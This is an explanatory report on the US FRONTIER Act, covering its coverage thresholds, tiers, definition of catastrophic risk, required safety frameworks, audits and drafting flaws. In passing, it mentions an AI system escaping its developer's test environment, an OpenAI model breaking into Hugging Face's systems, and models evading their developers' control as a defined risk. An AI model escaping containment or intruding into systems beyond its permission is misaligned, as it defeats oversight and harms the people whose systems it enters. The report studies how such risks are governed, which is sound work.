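# The Trahan–Obernolte FRONTIER Act on AI safety frameworks and independent audits

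## What the bill is and how it came about

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that would place the developers of the most advanced AI models under federal safety rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. The larger developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and submit to outside audits. Every developer of these models would have to report serious safety incidents to a new official in the Department of Commerce, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on the same matters. It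 will lapse if Congress does not pass it before early January 2027.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Capability is hard to measure and harder to define in a statute, so the bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than a set amount of computation.

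A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it tests its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. It might describe tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, set the result at which the company will treat the model as dangerous, and list the safeguards then required before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish such frameworks. The bill would make them compulsory for larger developers and let the government set their minimum contents. It is concerned with single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

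The bill includes two kinds of outside audit. Large developers would have a yearly compliance audit, which checks whether the company did what its framework promised. A company with a weak framework could pass this audit every year. For the very largest developers, the bill includes a continuing review of whether the framework itself is adequate, which only a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) could carry out.

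The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or displace, state law on the subjects it covers. It would set a ceiling rather than a floor, so states could not impose stricter requirements. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan identifies frontier safety statutes in California, New York and Illinois as the laws the sponsors meant to preempt.

### From the failed moratorium to the June draft

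Early proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws offered little to replace them. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the clause set no federal safety rules. The Senate voted 99–1 to strike it on 1 July 2025. Supporters of preemption tried again later that year through the annual defense bill and failed. Meanwhile, states continued to pass their own laws, and by June 2026 California and New York had enacted frontier safety laws and a similar Illinois bill awaited the governor's signature.

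The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that Obernolte and Trahan both worked on the House Bipartisan AI Task Force, which Obernolte co-chaired, and that both sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee. One motive Trahan gave was the April 2026 announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. A few days before the two members published their draft, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

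The draft came out on 4 June 2026 as the Great American AI Act. It was a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before formally introducing a bill, as Obernolte said in the announcement, Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia also joined the release. In an op-ed the same day, Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties."

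The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a very broad text with four titles, only the first of which deals mainly with frontier models. The others cover the workforce (school curricula, scholarships, better data on jobs that AI displaces), cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, and they even include a section on liquid cooling. By DLA Piper's count, the Act incorporates text from twelve existing bipartisan bills.

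That first title already contained early versions of most of the FRONTIER Act's provisions. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before to publish a safety framework and hire an IVO to check twice a year whether they complied with the law and whether their safeguards were adequate. The overseer would have been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. According to DLA Piper, these provisions borrowed heavily from the California, New York and Illinois measures, and only the Illinois one required outside audits. The draft would have displaced all three state measures.

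That last step drew most of the criticism. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* collected the other early reactions. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group had started running advertisements in Massachusetts that week to press Trahan on the issue. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the effort but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing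 duties that might expose trade secrets.

### What changed by July

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. The sponsors did drop the draft's workforce, research and cybersecurity titles, but they also rewrote the part they kept. The table compares the draft with the new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

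| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Length and scope | 269 pages; frontier AI, workforce, cybersecurity, research and international cooperation | 74 pages; frontier AI only |
| Companies covered | Frontier-model developers with over $50 million in revenue in the previous year; heavier duties above $500 million | Three tiers: any frontier developer; large (over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months); very large (over $5 billion and at least $10 billion) |
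| Overseeing body | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post |
| Emergency powers | No section on suspending models | Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation for employees and contractors | No section on the subject |
| State laws | Displaces laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Displaces state duties on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, with no end date |

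Much of the press coverage dates from June, so an article that cites a $500 million threshold or a three-year limit, or names the Center as regulator, describes the draft.

The sponsors narrowed the draft's preemption of state law but also made it permanent. The draft would have preempted any state law specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, whatever its purpose. The bill preempts state law on three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk, and leaves the rest of state AI law largely alone, which answers part of the criticism. The draft's preemption and its duties on developers would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Both are permanent in the bill, so a state that objects to the preemption would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

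The bill raises the threshold for IVO review from the draft's $500 million in yearly revenue to $5 billion over three years, plus $10 billion in AI spending, which would exempt some companies that the draft would have covered. Companies in the middle tier would face only the compliance audit. The bill also cuts the time developers have to report a critical safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours.

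The bill changes the overseer's duties as well as the office in charge. The Center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and much of the work the draft assigned to it was research and voluntary guidance. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would write binding rules, beginning with minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and would license the IVOs. Roll Call reported that the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for three years. The bill authorizes no sum for the new office and provides only for a fee on large developers to cover the cost of registering them.

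The bill does not mention the Center, but on 25 June the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to put the Center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The whistleblower section may have been dropped for a similar reason. The June draft included the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, another Obernolte bill, which Congress could still take up separately. Still, the FRONTIER Act itself would not protect an employee who reported a violation of it, and the sponsors did not explain the omission when they announced the bill.

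Their statements appear in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the draft, but did not say which comments led to which changes. Franklin stressed that the bill would reach only "the handful" of companies building the most powerful models. Houchin had talked mainly about competition with China and a patchwork of state laws in June, but now pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week. Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step that could pass.

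### Where the bill stands

On 23 July, the day the bill was introduced, the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, each for the parts within its jurisdiction. The sponsors are reasonably well placed there, since Obernolte and Trahan sit on Energy and Commerce and Franklin sits on Science, Space, and Technology. As of 9 September, the bill's entry on the tracking service LegiScan, *US HB9925* (2026), showed no further action. It listed only the six original sponsors and no companion bill in the Senate.

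Other AI bills moved through committee faster, but none of the eleven that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*).

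The FRONTIER Act has little time left to become law. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill will lapse unless the House and Senate pass it in identical form before then and it goes to the president for signature, either on its own or as part of a larger bill that Congress has to pass anyway. Its sponsors could introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and start again in committee. Even if Congress enacted the bill in the last days of the session, large developers would not have to publish their first safety frameworks under it until about January 2028, because the bill gives them a year.

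## Which models, companies and risks are covered

The amount of computation a company uses to train its models determines whether the FRONTIER Act applies to it, and its revenue and AI spending determine how many duties it has. Most of those duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines narrowly.

### The computing test

Section 2 of the House bill defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the bill's threshold is nearly five times that estimate. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25, a tenth as high, to identify models with "systemic risk".

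A foundation model must be trained on broad data, produce general-purpose output and be adaptable to many tasks. The bill would therefore not cover a system that only designs proteins, however much computation it took, even if it could help someone design a toxin.

The computation count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The bill does not mention computation a developer uses to produce training data. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. Moonshot's computation would probably not count towards Inkling's total.

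The bill is also unclear about companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a bank downloads a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it on its own records. If the original run counts, the bank now has a frontier model. But the bank itself used only a tiny fraction of that computation, and the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained such a model using the required amount, so the bank may not be one. Both readings are plausible, and the difference matters to many ordinary businesses.

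A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run of this size. The definition does not exempt universities or foreign companies that operate in interstate or foreign commerce.

### The three tiers

Every frontier developer has some duties. To enter the large tier, a company must have both over $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. For the very large tier, the thresholds are over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A company's status can change on the first day of any month.

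Revenue from any business counts, including Google's advertising. The spending test covers only AI and includes development, training, security and evaluation, whether the company records the money as an operating expense or an investment. The list leaves out the cost of running models for customers. This is a large exclusion, since OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

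A developer must count its affiliates' revenue and spending along with its own, but the bill defines an affiliate only as a company linked to another by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly. The opening words of the definition in California's frontier safety law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, include direct parents by covering anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the company. The bill's sponsors probably meant to include them too, but a developer with a rich direct parent could argue that the parent's revenue and spending don't count.

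Under section 6, duties accumulate, so a very large developer has all the duties of the two lower tiers as well as its own. The table shows how this applies to three invented companies that have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | $400 million | None | $30 billion |
| AI development spending over 36 months | $2 billion | $12 billion | $15 billion |
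| Tier | Large | Frontier developer only | Very large |
| Publish a report on each new model it releases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hire a yearly compliance auditor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Register and pay a fee | Yes | No | Yes |
| Report regularly on risks from internal use | Yes | No | Yes |
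| Retain an IVO to review its safety measures | No | No | Yes |

Birch has spent six times as much as Alder but would have far fewer duties, because it has no revenue. It would have to publish a model report only when it released a model to others. If it kept its model inside the company, it would have no duties to the government until a critical safety incident occurred, such as the theft of the model. The Secretary of Commerce could still issue an emergency order against it. The June draft would have required even less, since it exempted developers without revenue.

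If Birch then sold $60 million of services, it would become a large developer at the start of the next month. Once the bill's first year had passed, Birch would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor. It would not need an IVO until its revenue passed $5 billion.

### Who would be in each tier now

Developers seldom publish their training totals or a full breakdown of their spending, so any list of covered companies is an estimate. The top tier probably consists of the five companies whose computing Epoch AI tracks: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. If half of that goes to research and training, as in 2025, the total for the year would be about $25 billion, well above the $10 billion threshold. Google and Meta have ample revenue from their other businesses to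 fund spending above the threshold. SpaceXAI is the least certain to qualify because it had the least computing at the end of 2025.

Anthropic, which would probably still have been in the middle tier on 1 January 2026, shows how quickly a company can move up. Epoch AI reports that it spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and had revenue of about $4.5 billion. Its computing bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and nearly $10 billion more for the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Those 2026 figures include the cost of serving customers, but if even a third of the money went to development, Anthropic has passed $10 billion. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion.

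Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia easily meet the revenue threshold for the top tier and very likely meet the spending threshold. Each would join the tier when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, if it has not already.

The middle tier may be nearly empty, because a company in it must have trained a frontier model and spent $1 billion in three years, yet fall short of one of the top tier's thresholds. Well-funded start-ups such as Thinking Machines are candidates, but there are few good public figures on their training and budgets. Voronoi, drawing on Epoch's data, puts total spending by the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai at about $0.3 billion each. They would therefore be in the bottom tier at most, and only if they had trained a large enough model and operated in US commerce.

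Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Most probably belong to the top five companies, with perhaps a handful in the lower tiers, though this split is a rough guess. Epoch counted a base model and its later versions as one and left out unannounced models, so the bill could cover more.

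It can be hard for an outsider to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. In its 2025 list of large models, Epoch AI put Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below it. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranged from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side. The government would have some of the same difficulty, because only large and very large developers would have to register with the Under Secretary.

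### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk begins in almost the same words as California's. It requires a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Property can be intangible, which might include data or digital currency, but a fall in a company's share price does not count.

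The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available.
- The model acts with no meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

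The bill excludes some risks. A developer is not responsible for information that people could already get elsewhere in much the same form, but another company's foundation model does not count as such a source. The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include lawful military use. It does not cover harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

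Many serious harms fall outside this definition. If a chatbot encouraged hundreds of users to harm themselves over a year, no single incident would reach the threshold. Discrimination, job losses and election manipulation would not normally involve deaths or property damage. A gang that used a model to steal $2 billion would not qualify under the second route if its members closely supervised the model. Help with a conventional bomb would not count as weapons assistance, even if the bomb killed many people.

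Accidents are a more surprising gap. If a company let a model run a chemical plant and the model made a mistake that killed 60 people, the bill would probably not cover the disaster. The model would not have helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control. An accident is also not murder or assault, and the bill lists no crime of negligence.

Human-directed cyberattacks are harder to classify. They could count if the model gave special help with a "cyber weapon", but the bill does not define that term. It might cover only malicious software, or it might also include finding the security flaw that the software exploits.

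One argument for keeping the definition narrow is that auditors can check a company's precautions against a short list of disasters more easily than they can assess its effect on society. Another is that the bill's preemption of state law depends largely on this definition, so adding harms to it could stop states from requiring developers to report on those harms.

### The revenue condition

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, strongly supports the bill but sees a loophole in its requirement that very large developers meet both a revenue and a spending threshold. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before it sold anything, as Birch did, and never have to retain an IVO. King proposes that meeting either threshold should be enough.

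The sponsors want to spare smaller firms the cost of compliance. In the announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Franklin praised the bill for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments" and leaving start-ups free to build new technology. This is a good reason for the spending test, but it doesn't explain the revenue test. A company that has spent $12 billion can afford an auditor, and even if it has no customers, someone could steal its model or the company could lose control of it.

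Under King's remedy, however, a bank with $50 billion in revenue would need an IVO as soon as it became a frontier developer, even if it had spent very little on AI. This could happen to many companies if the courts decided that fine-tuning a downloaded model made a company a frontier developer. The remedy would also leave the middle tier unchanged, so a company with $8 billion in spending and no revenue would still not need a safety framework. It would be simpler to drop the revenue condition from both upper tiers and keep the spending one.

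### A computing threshold that can only rise

King also objects that the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the 10^26 threshold but never lower it. King points out that better training methods could let a developer reach the same capabilities with less computation, in which case the threshold ought to fall. The revenue and spending thresholds can also only be raised. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons.

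The bill's own criteria support him. They require the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a biological weapon, the Under Secretary would need a lower threshold to meet those criteria but would have no power to set one.

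There is good, though mostly indirect, evidence that efficiency varies widely and is improving. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating training computation from benchmark scores, the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2 scored like a model trained with 4.6 times the computation it actually used. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. That figure doesn't cover the cost of training, and the fall is partly due to cheaper chips. In July 2026, Fortune described Moonshot's Kimi K3 as close to the best American models. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said earlier that year that a shortage of computing forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency.

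This evidence doesn't establish an exact rate for training, but even a modest one would matter. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match a 10^26 model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations after two years, by the time of the first required review. The newer model could be just as dangerous, but its developer would have no obligations under the bill.

The argument for raising the threshold is that many more models are expected to cross it. Epoch AI estimates that computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and it projected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. A fixed threshold could eventually cover companies far behind the leaders, but the bill's revenue and spending tests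 already keep those companies out of the upper tiers. A small company that crossed a lower computing threshold would have to publish model reports and report incidents, but would not need an auditor.

The sponsors may also have wanted to stop an agency from extending its own reach without a vote in Congress, although they give no reason in their summary of the bill. An earlier federal bill with the same 10^26 test would instead have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update. That process could broaden or narrow the definition.

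King would at least let the Under Secretary lower the threshold. He would prefer to also add another trigger, so that a model that scored high enough on tests of dangerous abilities would count as a frontier model however much computation its training used. This would cover efficient models that the computing test missed. It could not replace the computing test, because a developer can estimate computation before training begins but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists.

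### Errors in the cross-references

The provision on raising thresholds also contains a drafting mistake. It refers to subsections (k), (l), (o) and (v) of section 2, but section 2 has only paragraphs numbered 1 to 22. Each letter's place in the alphabet matches a paragraph number, so (l), the twelfth letter, stands for paragraph 12, which defines a frontier model. The same mistake appears in the definition of a frontier developer and in the provision on rules for what counts as a significant change to a model or framework.

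A court would probably read the references as intended, because their meaning is clear enough. An error in section 5 could have more effect. That section lists the subsections that a very large developer can be fined for violating. The list includes (k), which lets state attorneys general sign up for reports and requires nothing of developers, but omits (l), which requires developers to keep their IVO reports for five years. The drafters probably meant (l), but as written, a developer that destroyed those reports would face no fine under section 5. A committee could correct all of these errors with a short amendment.

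## What developers must write, publish and follow

Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would let each large developer write its own safety rules and then make it follow them. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework has to apply to every frontier model the company has, and it has to explain how the company does nine things:

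1. Builds widely accepted national, international and industry practices into the framework.
2. Sets the risk thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability.
3. Assesses each model against those thresholds.
4. Uses the results to decide whether to release the model and whether to use it inside the company.
5. Has a third party assess the risk of crossing the thresholds and how well the safeguards work.
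6. Reviews and updates the framework, and decides when a change to a model calls for a new public report.
7. Protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) from theft and tampering.
8. Identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.
9. Runs its internal governance so that staff carry out the framework.

The list sets the topics a developer must cover, but the developer decides what to say about them. For instance, it must state its thresholds but can set them as high as it likes.

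The list also seems to be missing an item requiring the developer to describe its safeguards. The fourth and fifth items refer to "such mitigation", meaning those safeguards, but the only earlier mention of mitigation is in the first item, which concerns accepted industry methods. The bill defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a framework without safeguards would probably not qualify. Still, a committee could easily add the missing item.

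### How a promise becomes binding

Alder, the invented company in the middle tier, promises in its framework to have outside biologists test whether each new model helps people make pathogens, and to hold back any model that fails. Then a rival launches first, and Alder releases its next model without the test.

Alder has violated section 4(a) because it did not comply with its own framework, even though the model harms nobody and no federal law requires a test by biologists. The Attorney General could seek a fine and a court order requiring Alder to comply.

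If the framework had said that Alder "may consult outside biologists where appropriate", the same release would break no promise and probably no law, so Alder's lawyers would have good reason to prefer this wording.

Without a duty like this, a government needs a more complicated case to hold a company to its safety promises. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta argues that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive and that the company is a public nuisance (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. Under section 4(a), the government would only have to show that the company departed from its framework, without proving deception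 or danger to the public.

### What published frameworks promise

Companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A company that adopted the strongest of the twelve frameworks' provisions on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more without devising new provisions.

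The scores measure what a company wrote, which may be better or worse than what it does, and a company gets credit for having a process even if the process is poor. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which had also helped write the framework of G42, the third-ranked company.

The main weakness they found was vague language. Most companies defined their thresholds with terms such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift was meaningful. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick the model into ignoring them. Most used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development. If the bill had applied to these frameworks, a court would often have struggled to tell whether a company had broken them.

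California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the best available test of what happens when frameworks become compulsory. Like the bill, it requires large developers to publish a framework and fines them for violating it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded company frameworks a few weeks before the law took effect, and the *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded them again about six months after. The table shows those grades alongside the SaferAI scores for the five companies likely to be in the bill's top tier. SpaceXAI appears in the source documents under its older name, xAI.

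| Company | SaferAI score, 2025 | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Two companies improved, two got worse and one stayed the same, so there is no sign of a general improvement. These are small changes in the averaged opinions of an expert panel, and companies were also preparing for European rules, so the changes are weak evidence of SB 53's effect. The 2026 index found that the five companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. In xAI's case, no procedure linked a breach of a threshold to the decision whether to release the model.

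Some companies may also be keeping their more ambitious promises out of the binding document. TensorFeed, a little-known site, reports that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one, and that OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. The FRONTIER Act would allow this, because it requires a developer to comply only with the framework it publishes under section 4(a).

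There is less evidence on whether companies keep their promises. Stelling and colleagues describe one clear failure from before SB 53. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and test results), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, which is one of the bill's nine subjects.

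SB 53 has not made compliance much easier to observe. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit would provide that check, though an auditor can do little with a commitment that says only what a developer "may" do.

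### Changing the framework

A large developer would have to review its framework at least once a year and make any updates it considered appropriate. If it made a material (significant) change, it would have to publish a justification within 30 days. The Under Secretary would write criteria for which changes are material.

The 30 days run from the change, so the explanation can come afterwards. Without needing anyone's permission, Alder could drop its promise about biologists on Monday, release the untested model on Tuesday and explain the change the following month.

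Companies have weakened their frameworks. Google DeepMind's once had a threshold for models that accelerated AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace. Stelling and colleagues found that the next version referred only to "historical rates". xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. A month after releasing Grok 4, xAI published its final framework without such thresholds. The researchers found no clear justification for changes like these. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it removed its promise to pause development even if competitors continued.

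The bill would have made Google DeepMind and xAI explain their changes, as Anthropic did. That would help outsiders tell a sensible correction from a retreat, but it would not have prevented any of the changes. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Only a minimum standard that companies cannot lower themselves would prevent this.

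### Minimum requirements

Section 3(b) gives the Under Secretary 180 days from enactment to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks, which must cover at least everything in section 4(a). It also requires an annual review of the regulations. The regulations could, for example, require developers to state their thresholds in measurable terms or name the person who can stop a release.

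The June draft had a similar provision, which would have authorized the Secretary of Commerce to set minimum quality standards for both frameworks and reports on individual models (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The bill makes the rules on frameworks mandatory, but for model reports it mentions only rules on approaches, formats and procedures.

The bill does not clearly require developers to meet the minimum requirements. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the frameworks in section 4 as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements", but section 4(a) does not contain such wording. Its list of what a framework must satisfy does not include the regulations issued under section 3(b). The fines in section 4 apply to a developer that "violates this section", and the bill has no separate penalty for breaking those regulations.

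A developer could therefore argue that its framework is lawful if it addresses all nine subjects, however far it falls below the minimum. The government would reply that Congress must have meant the minimum to be binding, and that the regulations only spell out what section 4(a) requires. This reading fits the sponsors' purpose better, but a court might hesitate to fine a company for breaking a rule that the penalty clause does not mention. Adding a line to section 4(a) that requires frameworks to conform to the regulations would settle the matter. This would matter most for middle-tier developers, because an IVO would separately judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate.

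In *Congress Should Do Something*, an article on the June draft, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI (2026) argues that a minimum standard is needed because a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a document that meets every formal requirement but has almost no substance. His example is xAI, whose "barebones" framework describes its practices in cursory, general terms. He writes that California has no realistic way to demand more, whereas a federal agency with the power to make rules could.

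The SaferAI scores support his criticism, with a qualification. xAI's 2025 framework scored 5%, the lowest of the twelve frameworks, on what the company would do about risks. But it scored slightly above the median for identifying and analyzing them, and it was the only one to set out step by step how someone might use AI to make a biological weapon.

The main objection to detailed standards is that they would soon be out of date. King thinks one of the bill's greatest strengths is that it does not write today's technical standards into law. He expects such criteria to become badly calibrated at best, and perhaps irrelevant if the model itself stops being the right thing to regulate. This is a strong argument against putting test scores in a statute, but a weaker one against section 3(b), which leaves the details to regulations that the Under Secretary can change without Congress. Changing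 a regulation still normally means publishing a proposal and taking public comments, which can take months, and companies release new models several times a year.

Some requirements would also last longer than others. Stelling and colleagues found the largest gap between typical and best practice in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that copied the best provisions would have scored 75%. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk officers, board committees and internal audits for decades, and AI companies could adopt them now. In risk analysis, even the best provisions together scored only 39%, perhaps because good methods do not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law relied on severe-risk evaluations and comparable transparency reports, but nobody had yet developed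 the methods for them. The first regulations could therefore be strict about who makes decisions and who checks them, and more flexible about how companies test their models.

California has not settled how detailed frameworks should be either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, still listed this among the choices facing the state in November 2026.

The Under Secretary could also miss the deadline. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the bill establishes the position in a single line of its definitions. The June draft had given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation special powers to hire technical experts at higher pay, but the bill gives the new office no such powers. Within 180 days, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an Under Secretary, who would then have to hire staff, consult experts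 and finish several sets of rules. If the rules came late, developers would still have to publish their frameworks a year after enactment, with no minimum in force. Bullock adds that much depends on how seriously the Commerce Department takes the work, and that Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

### Reports on individual models

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model before or when deploying it. Much of the report would be product information: a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The rest would list each assessment of catastrophic risk the developer conducted under its framework, the results, the extent to which it used a third party and any other steps it took under the framework. The report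 would have to be machine-readable so that others can check its claims more easily.

Birch, the hypothetical company with no revenue, would have almost nothing to put in the safety part of its report, because it needs no framework and so has no assessments "pursuant to" one. If Birch gave its model away, its report could list the languages the model supports but omit whether the model can help make a weapon.

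A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to others, but giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company could therefore send a model to outside testers without publishing anything. A substantial modification is a significant change in how the company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that calls for a new risk assessment. This definition does not clearly cover further training that makes a released model much more capable. The developer might have to treat the result as a new model, and the Under Secretary's criteria for modifications would need to address this case.

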